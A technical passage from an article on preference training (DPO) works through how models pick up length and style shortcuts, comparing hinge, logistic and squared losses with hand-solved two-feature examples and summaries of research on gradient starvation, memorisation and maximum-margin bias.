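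Length is not always the shortcut that separates pairs most easily. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studies preference data in which one model writes the chosen responses and another writes the rejected ones. Length difference was a trivial shortcut when both models were Qwen models or both were Gemma models, but not when both were Olmo 2 models. In an Olmo 2 dataset with little length bias, formatting habits such as bold text were enough to tell the two models' responses apart. In data like these, nearly every pair could agree with a stylistic shortcut, so a stopping loss would have few pairs left to learn from that oppose it. The direction of the length shortcut can also vary. For the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues found to penalise verbosity, the rule to test would be "shorter is better".

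### Distinguishable behaviours and the first gradient step

Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, studied the speed of learning using pairs of one-word answers rather than full responses. They asked Llama-2-7B whether it would say statements that either fit or contradict a persona, such as agreeableness. For the 500 statements that fit the persona, "Yes" was the chosen answer and "No" the rejected one. For the 500 that did not fit, the labels were reversed.

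Im and Li call a behaviour more distinguishable if the model's internal representations of the two groups of statements are further apart on average. DPO reduced the loss faster on more distinguishable behaviours, whether they trained only the output layer or the whole model. When they trained on two behaviours at once, the more distinguishable one still improved faster. They found the same effect of distinguishability in Mistral-7B.

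The first training step shows where the advantage comes from. For behaviour i, let bᵢ be the average representation of the statements that fit minus the average representation of those that don't. All pairs have the same weight at that point. A statement that fits pushes the output layer toward saying "Yes" to its representation, and a statement that doesn't fit pushes it the other way. Over m behaviours with equal numbers of statements, these pushes add up to a step in the direction

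b̄ = (b₁ + b₂ + … + b_m)/m,

and the step improves behaviour i by an amount proportional to the dot product b̄ · bᵢ. Suppose there are two behaviours whose difference vectors are perpendicular, with lengths 3 and 1. The dot products are 4.5 and 0.5. The first behaviour is three times as distinguishable but improves nine times as much.

Im and Li also prove that the output layer changes by at most a constant times t · d^(Δ − 1/2) after t steps, where d is the dimension of the representations and d^Δ is the distance between the two groups' averages. This bound limits how fast a less distinguishable behaviour can change the model, but it does not guarantee that a more distinguishable one changes it faster. Another of their theorems guarantees a minimum rate of improvement that grows with the distance, if the representations within each group vary little.

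Applying this to shortcuts requires assuming that features of responses work like behaviours, because every answer in these experiments was "Yes" or "No" and length played no part. Under that assumption, the first step depends on the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. A feature contributes more to that average if the model represents it strongly and it consistently favours the chosen response. Length may be easy to represent, but it doesn't favour the chosen response very consistently. If it favours the chosen response in 58% of pairs and the rejected one in 42%, and the gaps are about equally large, 84% of the pairs cancel out. The model could still first learn a more weakly represented feature that nearly always favours the chosen response. Im and Li's result therefore makes it plausible that a model learns an obvious shortcut early, but doesn't establish it for length.

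### A stable learning order that length does not explain

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured the order in which DPO learns individual pairs. They define a pair's learned step as the earliest training step after which its margin stays above 0.4. They measured it on 300 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by a language model, so that the result would not depend on when a pair appeared in training. They trained each of four models on ten random subsets of the training data, for 40 runs in total. The order was much the same across runs, so whether a pair is easy or hard is largely a property of the pair.

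Finding the learned step requires checking every pair after each update, so Gao and colleagues looked for a measure that needed less computation. They trained a model on half of the data, computed the DPO loss on the other half, then swapped the halves, repeating this for three random splits. The average validation loss correlated with the average learned step at 0.92 to 0.93 for each of the four models.

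A pair with a margin of 0.4 has only begun to separate. Its logistic weight has fallen from 0.50 at the start to 0.40. A hinge loss with its threshold at 1 still gives it full weight. The learned step therefore shows which pairs start to separate early, but it doesn't show which ones a stopping loss would drop first.

If length determined which pairs a model separates first, the easy pairs should mostly have longer chosen responses. Gao and colleagues divided a dataset into easy, medium and difficult pairs by validation loss, then compared the length difference between chosen and rejected responses across the three groups. The distributions overlapped heavily, with no significant trend.

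The individual pairs they print are even clearer evidence against length as the explanation. In the three easiest pairs from Argilla's mix of 7,000, the chosen response is short and correct, and the rejected one is long and written in the voice of an excited toddler. These pairs are therefore shortcut-opposing for length. In one, the user asks for the missing spaces in a sentence about car roof railings. The chosen response adds them, while the rejected response explains what roof railings are, with stage directions such as "\*giggle\*" and "\*bounce bounce\*".

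Three pairs are only an illustration, but they fit the idea that models learn conspicuous features first. The conspicuous feature here was tone, which was also a good reason to prefer the other answer. Length may still have had some influence among the easier pairs, since Selective DPO, Gao and colleagues' method of keeping only those pairs, tends to favour longer responses.

A model can also separate a pair early because one response is clearly better. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), Pang, Zhu and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings and trained a Llama-3-8B model on 5,000 pairs from each. The loss fell fastest and the margins grew widest on the pairs with the largest rating gaps. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports a similar pattern for pairs in which the chosen response was the prompt's highest-scoring one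 and the rejected response scored lower. The training loss was lowest when the rejected response was the worst available, and it stagnated when the rejected response was also very good.

Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant relation between the rating gap and the difficulty of a pair. The two results are compatible if the gap has a modest effect that is visible when a model trains on thousands of similar pairs, but predicts little about a single pair in a mixed dataset. Ratings are also an imperfect measure of quality, because the language models and reward models that produce them may favour long or elaborate answers.

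### Length under limited capacity

If length is one of the first things a model learns, it should matter most in a model that has little capacity to learn anything else. In their study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They sampled responses from each DPO model and fitted the regression

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = γ|y| + error,

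where |y| is the length of the response and γ is the fitted coefficient. The left side is the implicit reward without the factor β. They then compared R², the share of the variation in this quantity that length accounts for.

R² was higher for smaller models, especially the 1-billion-parameter model, and under a tighter KL budget, which keeps the model closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues hypothesise that a model with capacity limited by either its size or its KL budget relies more on simple features when it extrapolates. They cite Im and Li as evidence that methods such as DPO prioritise features by complexity and prevalence, but Im and Li varied neither feature complexity nor response length.

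Part of this correlation would exist even if the model had no preference for length. The implicit reward of a response is a sum over its tokens. When the response is sampled from the trained model, the expected contribution of each token is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Longer samples therefore tend to have a higher implicit reward in any model that differs from its reference. Comparing R² between models is more informative than looking at its level, but the differences could also reflect how evenly each model's changes are spread across tokens. The regression supports the view that models learn length early, but it does not measure when they learn it.

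### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Two ideas from research on classifiers may explain these patterns. The first is **simplicity bias**. Neural networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple predictive features before complex ones, and often rely on the simple ones even when a complex feature predicts the labels better. A response's length and formatting are simpler features than its correctness because a model can detect them without knowing the subject.

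**Gradient starvation** can follow. Once a simple feature has given an example a wide margin, the example has little weight, so every other feature that predicts its label receives little gradient from it. For example, if length alone has brought a shortcut-agreeing pair to a margin of 3, the model learns about accuracy from that pair at a tenth of the original rate under the logistic loss.

Simplicity bias concerns which feature a model learns first, and in DPO the shape of the loss does not affect the direction of the first step. Starvation comes from the shape of the loss, and it is complete on the pairs that a stopping loss drops. Even if most of those pairs agree with the shortcut, dropping them stops them not only from reinforcing the shortcut but also from teaching the intended feature.

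In real preference data, pairs that oppose the shortcut limit the starvation. Every training image in the stars-and-moons data agreed with the location shortcut, so a model could use location to bring the loss on all of them close to zero. It can't do the same with length when 37% to 44% of pairs oppose that shortcut, as in the datasets of Singhal and colleagues. Length alone would produce margins of 0.23 to 0.54 there, and at those margins the pairs that agree with the shortcut keep 89% to 74% of their starting weight. Serious starvation is more likely on pairs with large length differences, or in data where one model wrote all the chosen responses.

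Models do not always learn features one at a time. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) trains a small network on 1,024 features that differ in importance. When the network stores the features without overlap, it learns them strictly in order of importance, and after 1,000 steps it has learned about 400 while the rest remain at their starting values. When it has to store them in overlapping form, it learns all of them in parallel. This toy model shows that learning a strong feature need not delay learning a weak one, but it bears only indirectly on length because its learning order follows importance rather than simplicity.

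### Four kinds of hard pair

The argument for stopping relies on the shortcut-opposing pairs that remain in training, but a pair can remain unseparated for at least four reasons.

- **Shortcut-opposing pairs.** The labels are right, but the shortcut points the wrong way, as in the pair about exercise where the short answer beats the padded one.
- **Mislabelled pairs.** The annotator or the automatic rater chose the worse response. In one of the hardest pairs in Gao and colleagues, the user asks for punctuation in a short line about a ferry trip. The rejected response supplies it and nothing else. The chosen response adds a travel description that nobody requested.
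- **Pairs of nearly equal quality.** Two accurate summaries might differ only in a choice of words, so that a second annotator could easily prefer the other one. Pang and colleagues found that the ratings differed by less than one point in about half of the pairs in both UltraFeedback and the Argilla mix.
- **Pairs beyond the model's ability.** The labels are right, but the model can't tell why. One of Gao and colleagues' examples asks for a translation from Japanese into Filipino, which a mostly English-speaking seven-billion-parameter model may be unable to judge.

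A pair can belong to more than one category. Another of their examples asks for the sum of an eight-digit and a fifteen-digit number, without commentary. The chosen response is just the equation, and the rejected one is a longer sentence with the wrong total. This pair is shortcut-opposing, and it may also be too hard for the model.

How common each kind is remains uncertain. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that in 20–30% of pairs in popular datasets, a reward model scored the rejected response at least as high as the chosen one. Some of those pairs must be mislabelled, but a reward model that favours longer responses would also misrank many correctly labelled shortcut-opposing pairs, so the figure doesn't separate the two kinds.

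Gao and colleagues tested the mislabelling explanation by reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs. Training on those pairs still made the model worse, which suggests wrong labels were not the main problem. As evidence for limits of ability, they found that a 3-billion-parameter model did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, while a 14-billion-parameter model did best on the easiest 81%.

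The margin alone does not show which of the four kinds a pair is. At m = −1, the logistic loss gives a pair a weight of 0.73 whatever the reason for the error. The resulting update corrects the shortcut if the pair is shortcut-opposing, but teaches the model the wrong preference if the pair is mislabelled. If the responses are about equally good, the update is mostly noise. If the pair is beyond the model's ability, the model may reduce the loss by memorising the pair or by picking up an irrelevant difference between the responses. On average, though, a smaller margin indicates a greater risk of error. *CAMEL* (2026) finds that when Qwen3-14B judges pairs from three preference datasets, its accuracy rises steadily with the margin between the log probabilities of its two possible verdicts.

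Telling the causes apart requires information from outside the loss. Rewriting a response at a different length while keeping its content, as RM-Bench does, can show whether length caused a misranking. A second annotation can expose a wrong label or a near tie, and a larger model may correctly rank a pair that was too hard for a smaller one.

The history of a pair's margin can sometimes help distinguish a shortcut-opposing pair from a mislabelled one. On Stack and RLCD, Singhal and colleagues found that pairs whose margins varied more during training tended to have higher margins, a sign that the model was learning something from them. A shortcut-opposing pair's margin might vary in this way, falling while the model learns the shortcut and recovering once it learns the intended feature. But if the model never learns the intended feature, the margin stays negative, as it would for a mislabelled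 pair.

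## A two-feature example of what stopping does to a shortcut

The argument that a stopping loss weakens a shortcut has four premises:

1. The pairs that a model separates early agree with the shortcut more often than the other pairs do.
2. Further updates on those pairs would strengthen the shortcut.
3. In the pairs that remain, the labels favour the intended feature, even where the shortcut points the other way.
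4. The model learns the intended feature from the remaining pairs instead of memorising them.

We can solve a model with two features by hand, and we can change its training data to see what happens when a premise fails.

### The model

Let Δq be how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one, and Δs how much longer it is, in arbitrary units. The margin is

m = w_q·Δq + w_s·Δs.

Training starts with both weights at zero. The length weight w_s is the shortcut, and an ideal model would keep it at zero. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) splits the DPO margin into an intended and a spurious part in the same way. If a language model's log probabilities were linear in a fixed set of features, DPO would be exactly logistic regression on differences like these. Real models change their features as they learn, so the example can show that an effect is possible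 but not how large it is in practice.

Each pair moves the weights in the direction (Δq, Δs) by an amount proportional to its pair weight. The figures below are calculated rather than measured, and they assume plain gradient descent in small steps on the whole dataset. "Training time" means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

### Case 1: labels follow quality

Suppose the better response always wins. In 80% of pairs it is also longer, with (Δq, Δs) = (1, 2), and in the other 20% it is shorter, with (1, −2). The average difference is (1, 1.2), so the weights first move in that direction under every loss. Quality predicts every label and length predicts only 80% of them, but the length weight grows faster because the length gaps are twice as large as the quality gaps.

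This first movement ranks the shortcut-agreeing pairs correctly but misranks the shortcut-opposing ones. Under a hinge loss with its threshold at 1, the agreeing pairs stop contributing to the gradient when the weights reach about (0.29, 0.35). The opposing pairs then have a margin of −0.41, so they still move the weights in the direction (1, −2), which increases the weight on quality and reduces the weight on length.

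The agreeing pairs return to training whenever their margin falls below the threshold. A step along (1, −2) lowers their margin, because they lose more from the smaller length weight than they gain from the larger quality weight. Once below the threshold, they contribute updates that raise their margin until they reach it and stop again. On average they contribute 15% of their full weight, and the model's weights move in a straight line to (1, 0). At that point every margin is exactly 1, the loss is zero, and the shortcut is gone. The agreeing pairs still supply more than a third of the growth in the quality weight during this move.

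The squared loss also ends at (1, 0), but its length weight peaks at 0.20 during training, compared with 0.35 under the hinge loss. No margin exceeds 1 along this path, so the loss never pushes a pair's margin back down. The truncated quadratic loss would follow the same path, so the reversal does not help remove the shortcut here.

Under the logistic loss, the length weight rises to about 0.47 and then falls slowly toward a positive limit. At large margins a pair's weight is close to e^(−m), so the two groups' pushes on length cancel when

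0.8·e^(−(w_q + 2w_s)) = 0.2·e^(−(w_q − 2w_s)), or w_s = ln(4)/4 ≈ 0.35.

The quality weight keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of training time, so length matters less and less relative to quality. The length weight falls to a twentieth of the quality weight at a training time of about 1,300, whereas the hinge loss reaches (1, 0) at a training time of 2.5. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) derived a similar contrast for a small network with one hidden layer. Under the hinge loss, the network's output reached the target quickly and learning stopped, while under the logistic loss the output kept growing, but more slowly than the logarithm of time.

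All four premises hold here, and stopping removes the shortcut faster and more completely, but the logistic loss also ends up ranking every pair correctly. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) reports the same result in a similar classification problem, where a shortcut agreed with 90% of the labels and was five times as strong as the intended feature. With an ordinary logistic-type loss, the model learned the shortcut first, then shifted to the intended feature to classify the exceptions correctly.

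The hinge loss can also be the worst choice if training ends early, because it keeps the agreeing pairs at full weight until they reach the threshold. When the quality weight reaches 0.29, the length weight is 0.35 under the hinge loss, 0.28 under the logistic loss and 0.20 under the squared loss.

### How much of Case 1 depends on the data

The second premise applies to individual updates on agreeing pairs, which strengthen the shortcut, but training as a whole does not always strengthen it. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, argue that if a spurious feature is more common in preferred outputs, its weight keeps growing as DPO training continues. Length meets that condition in Case 1, but its weight peaks and then declines because the opposing pairs gain relative influence as the agreeing ones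 separate.

The share of opposing pairs determines how quickly the shortcut disappears. If they make up 1% of the data instead of 20%, the hinge loss still reaches (1, 0), but the slide takes a training time of about 50 instead of 2.2. This delay is a mild form of gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more severe example, in which a network has to separate two classes of points in a plane. When the classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned to use both axes. After a small shift left a narrow gap between the classes, it used only the horizontal axis, even with longer training, because no misclassified points remained to make it learn the vertical one.

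Removing the shortcut completely also depends on convenient numbers. Suppose the quality gap is 2 in the opposing pairs and 1 in the agreeing ones, perhaps because a short answer has to be much better to win. The hinge and squared losses then both end at (0.67, 0.17), and the logistic loss approaches the same ratio of 4 to 1. The model ranks all its training pairs correctly but still prefers the longer of two equally good answers. If the larger quality gap is in the agreeing pairs instead, the result is (0.67, −0.17), and the model prefers the shorter answer.

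The model usually keeps some weight on length. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a linear approximation to DPO, a spurious feature almost always keeps some weight if it favours the chosen response on average or is correlated with the intended feature. Case 1 is an exception only because every pair has the same quality gap.

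The first premise can fail when the opposing pairs have a very large quality gap, because they may then separate first. The easy pairs from Gao and colleagues, where a short, correct answer beat a long one in the voice of a toddler, have such a gap. Suppose the opposing pairs are (5, −2) and still make up 20% of the data. Under the hinge loss they reach the threshold first, at weights of about (0.27, 0.18). After that, only the agreeing pairs change the weights, in the direction (1, 2), and training ends at (0.35, 0.33). The ratio of the length weight to the quality weight rises from 0.67 to 0.95 during this second stage.

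Switching to a fading loss does not help here. The logistic loss also takes weight away from the opposing pairs, and its ratio eventually approaches 1. Keeping every pair at full weight until the agreeing pairs reached the threshold would have left the ratio at 0.67.

### Case 2: the loss ignores misranked pairs

This case uses the same data as Case 1, but with a loss that gives no weight to pairs with a negative margin. A developer might choose such a loss believing that badly ranked pairs are mislabelled.

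All pairs start at a margin of zero, so all of them contribute to the first step, which moves the weights along (1, 1.2). This step gives every opposing pair a negative margin, which removes it from training. After that, only the agreeing pairs change the weights, moving them along (1, 2). If the loss also stops at a margin of 1 and the first step is small, the weights end at about (0.2, 0.4). Length then supplies 0.8 of each agreeing pair's margin and quality only 0.2. The opposing pairs end with a margin of about −0.6, and training doesn't correct this because they no longer contribute to the updates. Without the upper threshold, the weights would keep growing in the same ratio.

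The third premise fails because the remaining pairs are no longer the ones that could correct the shortcut. The model ends up where it would have if the dataset had contained no opposing pairs. Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested such data by brightening every photograph of a dog, darkening every photograph of a cat, and training a network to tell them apart. It classified modified test images with 100% accuracy and unmodified ones with 43.2%. The training images still showed the animals' shapes and textures, but brightness alone was enough to fit the labels.

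The damage in Case 2 depends on when the loss starts ignoring pairs. In Case 1, the hinge loss ranks the opposing pairs correctly once the weights pass (0.5, 0.25). If the rule for ignoring pairs took effect only after that point, it would ignore none of the opposing pairs.

### Case 3: annotators favour length

In the first two cases, the higher-quality response always won. Raheja and Pochhi state that human annotators and reward models prefer longer responses even when quality is held constant. Suppose the higher-quality response now wins 95% of the time when it is longer, but only 40% of the time when it is shorter. The feature gaps are the same as before.

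With only two types of pair and two weights, the model can give each type whatever margin minimises its loss. Let η be the probability that the higher-quality response wins, and let m be its score minus the other response's. The expected loss for that type of pair is

η·f(m) + (1 − η)·f(−m),

and the margin that minimises it depends on f. Mey and Loog (2019), in *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation*, use this minimiser to determine whether a classifier's output reveals the probability of a label. For the three main losses, the results are as follows.

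| Loss | Best margin at win rate η | Agreeing pairs (η = 0.95) | Opposing pairs (η = 0.40) | Resulting (w_q, w_s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 if η is above ½, −1 if below | 1 | −1 | (0, 0.5) |
| Squared | 2η − 1 | 0.9 | −0.2 | (0.35, 0.275) |
| Logistic | ln(η/(1 − η)) | 2.94 | −0.41 | (1.27, 0.84) |

The last column comes from setting w_q + 2w_s and w_q − 2w_s equal to the two margins and solving. For the hinge loss, the equations are w_q + 2w_s = 1 and w_q − 2w_s = −1, so the quality weight is exactly zero, even though the better response wins 84% of all pairs.

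The hinge loss recovers only the majority choice. It gives a margin of 1 to any type of pair that the better response usually wins, whether the win rate is 51% or 99%, so its margins would be the same if length changed the win rate from 100% to 0% instead of from 95% to 40%. A logistic margin m can be converted back into the win rate with σ(m), and a squared-loss margin with (m + 1)/2. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) points out that this loss of information makes the hinge loss unsuitable for estimating probabilities. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) explains that the hinge loss still works for classification because choosing the more likely label requires only the correct sign, not the label's probability.

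On these training pairs, all three models pick the longer response every time and disagree with 12% of the labels. They differ on pairs unlike these. If two responses are equally long and one is better by one unit, the hinge model scores them equally, while the logistic model gives the better one a 78% chance of being preferred. If the better response is shorter by one unit instead of two, the hinge model picks the worse response and the other two models pick the better one. Accuracy on held-out pairs like those in training would not reveal the difference.

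The hinge result is also unstable. If the better response won 60% of the opposing pairs instead of 40%, the best hinge weights would jump from (0, 0.5) to (1, 0), with no weight on length. The squared-loss weights would change to (0.55, 0.175) and the logistic weights to (1.67, 0.63). So the hinge loss can remove the annotators' length bias from the model entirely when that bias is moderate, but when the bias is slightly stronger, the model can learn only length.

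The third premise fails here, as it did in Case 2, but for a different reason. The opposing pairs stay in training at full weight, but most of their labels favour the longer response, so keeping them no longer corrects the shortcut.

The hinge loss discards information about quality because its slope is constant, not because it stops. At every margin up to the threshold, the more frequent label pushes harder than the less frequent one. The truncated quadratic loss also stops, but the push from the more frequent label weakens as the margin grows, until it balances the push from the less frequent one. For margins between −1 and 1, this loss has the same expected value as the squared loss, so its optimum is also (0.35, 0.275) and it recovers the win rates.

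### Case 4: the model can memorise pairs

In the first three cases, the model could correct its errors on opposing pairs only by changing the weights on quality and length. A large network can also fit a pair using details unique to that pair, such as an unusual name in one of the responses.

Take ten pairs with the same gaps and labels as in Case 1, eight agreeing and two opposing. Give each pair i a private feature of size z, which is zero for every other pair, so that its margin becomes

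mᵢ = w_q·Δq + w_s·Δs + z·uᵢ,

where uᵢ is a weight that affects only that pair. With z² = 40, training under the hinge loss ends with every margin at exactly 1, as in Case 1, but the margins have different sources.

| Part of the margin | Agreeing pair in training | Opposing pair in training | New opposing pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Length | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
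| Private feature | 0.58 | 1.08 | 0 |
| Total margin | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.08 |

The model has memorised the opposing pairs. Their private features supply the whole margin and offset the error from length, so the loss on these pairs is zero and training on them no longer weakens the shortcut. A new opposing pair has no memorised feature, so the model misranks it.

The fourth premise fails in this case. The other three hold: the agreeing pairs separate first, further updates on them would strengthen the length weight, and the opposing pairs are correctly labelled.

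Changing the shape of the loss doesn't solve this problem. The squared loss reaches the same weights as the hinge loss, and the logistic loss approaches the same ratio between them, by a theorem on maximum-margin classifiers. Raising the hinge threshold multiplies all the weights by the same number and changes no ranking. At the end of training, the ratio of length to quality is

w_s/w_q = 6z²/(128 + 5z²).

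Without private features the ratio is 0, as in Case 1. The model starts to misrank new opposing pairs when z² exceeds about 18. As z grows further, the ratio approaches 1.2, the same ratio as in the first step. A model that memorises easily therefore keeps roughly the mix of features it learned at the start.

Quality alone fits every pair perfectly at weights of (1, 0), so the model could have avoided memorising. But gradient descent from zero tends to find solutions with small weights, and the squared weights sum to 1 in the quality-only solution and 0.17 in the solution with memorisation. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) explain the preference for the shortcut by counting the examples a model has to memorise. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the exceptions, whereas one that uses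 a noisy intended feature has to memorise every example where the noise is misleading, so the shortcut requires less memorising when exceptions are rare.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the problem can occur even when the intended feature always predicts the label. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with one such feature, a shortcut ten times as strong that agreed with 90% of the labels, and 298 features of random noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training. In testing, its accuracy was about 90% on examples that agreed with the shortcut and about 30% on those that didn't. The classifier had fewer features than examples, so memorising the exceptions did not require a feature unique to each one.

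Bayat and colleagues found the same when they added example-specific features to their classification problem. The model still learned the shortcut first, but then fitted the exceptions through the added features and never shifted to the intended feature. Neural networks may store exceptions in a similar way. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that a small set of neurons strongly affects a network's training performance on examples that oppose a shortcut, but barely affects its performance on other training examples. Accuracy on those opposing examples is high in training but poor in testing.

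Two conditions make memorisation less of a threat in preference training than these experiments might suggest. The first is a large share of opposing pairs. If 40% of the ten pairs opposed the shortcut, close to the share in Singhal and colleagues' datasets, the ratio of length to quality could not exceed 0.4, however strong the private features were, and the model would correctly rank new opposing pairs with these gaps. Memorisation is more dangerous for shortcuts with few exceptions, such as the stylistic habits that distinguish two models' responses.

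The second condition is the number of passes through the data. Memorising a pair lowers its weight only if the model sees the pair again. In a single pass, the private weight for each pair is still zero when the model sees it, so the weights on quality and length develop as they would without private features. Preference training often lasts only one to three epochs, which allows much less memorisation than the thousands of epochs in Puli and colleagues' experiment.

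## Does stopping change where training ends? Evidence from classifiers

In the two-feature example, the hinge loss removed the shortcut quickly, while the logistic loss approached the same result only slowly. More generally, the two losses tend toward the same solution if some setting of the weights gets every training example right, and researchers have proved this for linear classifiers. Stopping can therefore change how training proceeds without changing where it ends. Researchers have also found that the shared solution can rely on a shortcut.

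These results are relevant to preference training because ranking a pair is a two-way classification. For a classifier with labels +1 and −1, the margin is the label times the model's output.

### The maximum-margin solution

A dataset is linearly separable if some weight vector w gives every example a positive margin. On such data the logistic loss has no minimum, because making w longer always lowers the loss further. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent nevertheless settles on a direction. After t steps,

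w(t) = ŵ · log t + a remainder that grows far more slowly,

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1:

ŵ = the w that minimises ‖w‖², subject to mᵢ ≥ 1 for every example i.

This is the maximum-margin solution. Among all weight vectors of a given length, the one pointing along ŵ has the largest smallest margin.

The result follows from how the logistic loss shrinks an example's weight in the gradient as its margin m grows. At large margins the weight is close to e^(−m), so an example with a margin of 5 has about 150 times the weight of one with a margin of 10. If w then doubles in length, the margins become 10 and 20, and the ratio grows to about 22,000. Eventually the examples with the smallest margins supply almost all of the gradient, so they determine the direction of w.

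The constraint mᵢ ≥ 1 is also what makes the hinge loss zero when its threshold is 1. Many weight vectors usually satisfy it, and adding a small enough penalty on ‖w‖² to the hinge loss selects the shortest, ŵ. Training with the logistic loss, with no penalty or threshold, therefore converges to the same direction as training with a lightly penalised hinge loss.

Without the penalty, training with the hinge loss stops at the first zero-loss point it reaches, which may not be ŵ. In the earlier variant where short answers won by a large quality gap, it ended at (0.35, 0.33), while ŵ is (0.33, 0.33). This difference is slight, but in general the difference depends on the starting weights. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) similarly reports that the maximum-margin direction is the same from any starting point, whereas the end point under losses with a finite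 minimum, such as the squared loss, can depend on where training began.

The theorem covers plain gradient descent on losses with exponential tails. Soudry and colleagues report that gradient descent on losses with polynomial tails does not converge to ŵ. In their small example, Adam also classified every point correctly, but its weights ended up pointing in a different direction. Puli and colleagues, however, cite later proofs that Adam has a similar maximum-margin bias. *Position* (2026), a paper on research practice, summarises work that extends the theorem to a class of deep networks and finds margins still growing on image benchmarks long after training begins.

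Training converges to the maximum-margin direction extremely slowly. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but the distance from that direction falls in proportion to 1/log t, so halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, its training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, but its validation error improved only from 9.1% to 8.9%. The gradient that a stopping loss would have removed was still changing the model, but only slightly.

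### When the end point relies on a shortcut

Nothing in the definition of ŵ favours the intended feature. Puli and colleagues built the linear problem from the previous section, with its 1,000 training examples and 300 features, to show that maximising the margin can favour a shortcut. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and the features

x = (B·z, y, δ).

Here z is the shortcut, B = 10 is its relative strength and δ is the random noise. The second feature is the label itself, so it predicts perfectly.

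They tested the classifier on data where the shortcut agreed with the label 10% of the time instead of 90%. A classifier that used only the second feature would have scored 100%. The one trained with ordinary logistic loss scored below 40%, even after 50,000 epochs. By then the training loss had fallen to around 10⁻⁹, so the optimiser had not got stuck at a poor solution.

The explanation lies in the length of the weight vector, and a rough calculation shows the trade-off.

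1. A weight of 1 on the perfect feature gives every example a margin of 1. The squared length of w is 1.
2. A weight of 1/B on the shortcut gives the agreeing examples a margin of 1 at a cost of only 1/B², or 0.01. But it gives the k exceptions a margin of −1.
3. The classifier can correct the exceptions by memorising their noise. Suppose its noise weights are γ times the sum of yᵢδᵢ over the exceptions. With d noise features, this raises each exception's margin by about γd, so γ = 2/d is enough to bring it from −1 to 1. The cost is about 4k/d.
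4. The noise weights also disturb the margins of the agreeing examples, but these disturbances average zero and have a typical size of 2√(k/d).

The total squared length is 1/B² + 4k/d. When there are many more noise features than exceptions, this is far below 1, and the disturbances in step 4 are also small. The shortest solution then combines the shortcut with memorised noise.

Theorem 1 in the paper shows that if fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions, and both d and B are large enough, then with high probability the maximum-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature. It therefore does no better than chance on new exceptions. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, and the experiment is at the edge of its conditions. With about 100 exceptions and 298 noise features, the rough construction above would have a squared weight norm of about 1.35,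 so the trained classifier presumably achieved a smaller norm by mixing all three kinds of feature.

This result counts against the simplest argument for stopping. A hinge loss with a small norm penalty has the same solution ŵ, so a model trained with it on this problem would also rely on the shortcut. The shortcut solution already has zero hinge loss, so moving away from it cannot reduce the hinge loss.

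### Losses that equalise margins

Unlike a classifier that uses only the shortcut, one that uses only the perfect feature gives every example the same margin. Puli and colleagues prove the converse in Theorem 2: if there are more training examples than features, a linear classifier with the same positive margin on every example must, with probability 1, put all its weight on the perfect feature. Equal margins impose 1,000 equations on 300 weights here. Putting all the weight on the perfect feature satisfies them all, and random noise rules out any other solution.

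Only a reversing loss, which pushes large margins down as well as small ones up, can produce equal margins. One example is the squared loss with its target at 1, which reaches zero only when every margin is exactly 1. Puli and colleagues propose several other reversing losses, which they call margin control.

Their σ-damped loss applies the logistic loss to a modified margin,

g(m) = m · (1 − σ(m/T)),

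where T is a temperature. For small m the factor in brackets is about ½, and for large m it shrinks toward zero faster than m grows. So g rises, peaks and falls back. With u = m/T, g equals T·u/(1 + e^u), and setting its derivative to zero gives

(u − 1)e^u = 1, so u ≈ 1.278.

At that point u/(1 + e^u) equals u − 1, so the peak of g is 0.278T. The logistic loss decreases as its input grows, so the σ-damped loss is lowest at this peak, where the margin is 1.278T. The paper gives this margin as 0.278T, which is the value of the damped input.

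Spectral decoupling, from *Gradient Starvation*, adds a penalty of λm² to the logistic loss, and the "marg-log" loss adds λ log(1 + m²). The σ-stitch loss is the logistic loss up to a margin of u and its mirror image above that. Differentiating each loss gives the following weights, with the logistic loss for comparison.

| Loss | Weight | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 | Margin at which the push reverses |
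|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | σ(−m) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 | Never |
| σ-damped, T = 1 | σ(−g) · g′(m) | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.03 | −0.04 | 1.28 |
| Spectral decoupling, λ = 0.1 | σ(−m) − 2λm | 1.28 | 0.50 | 0.07 | −0.55 | 1.18 |
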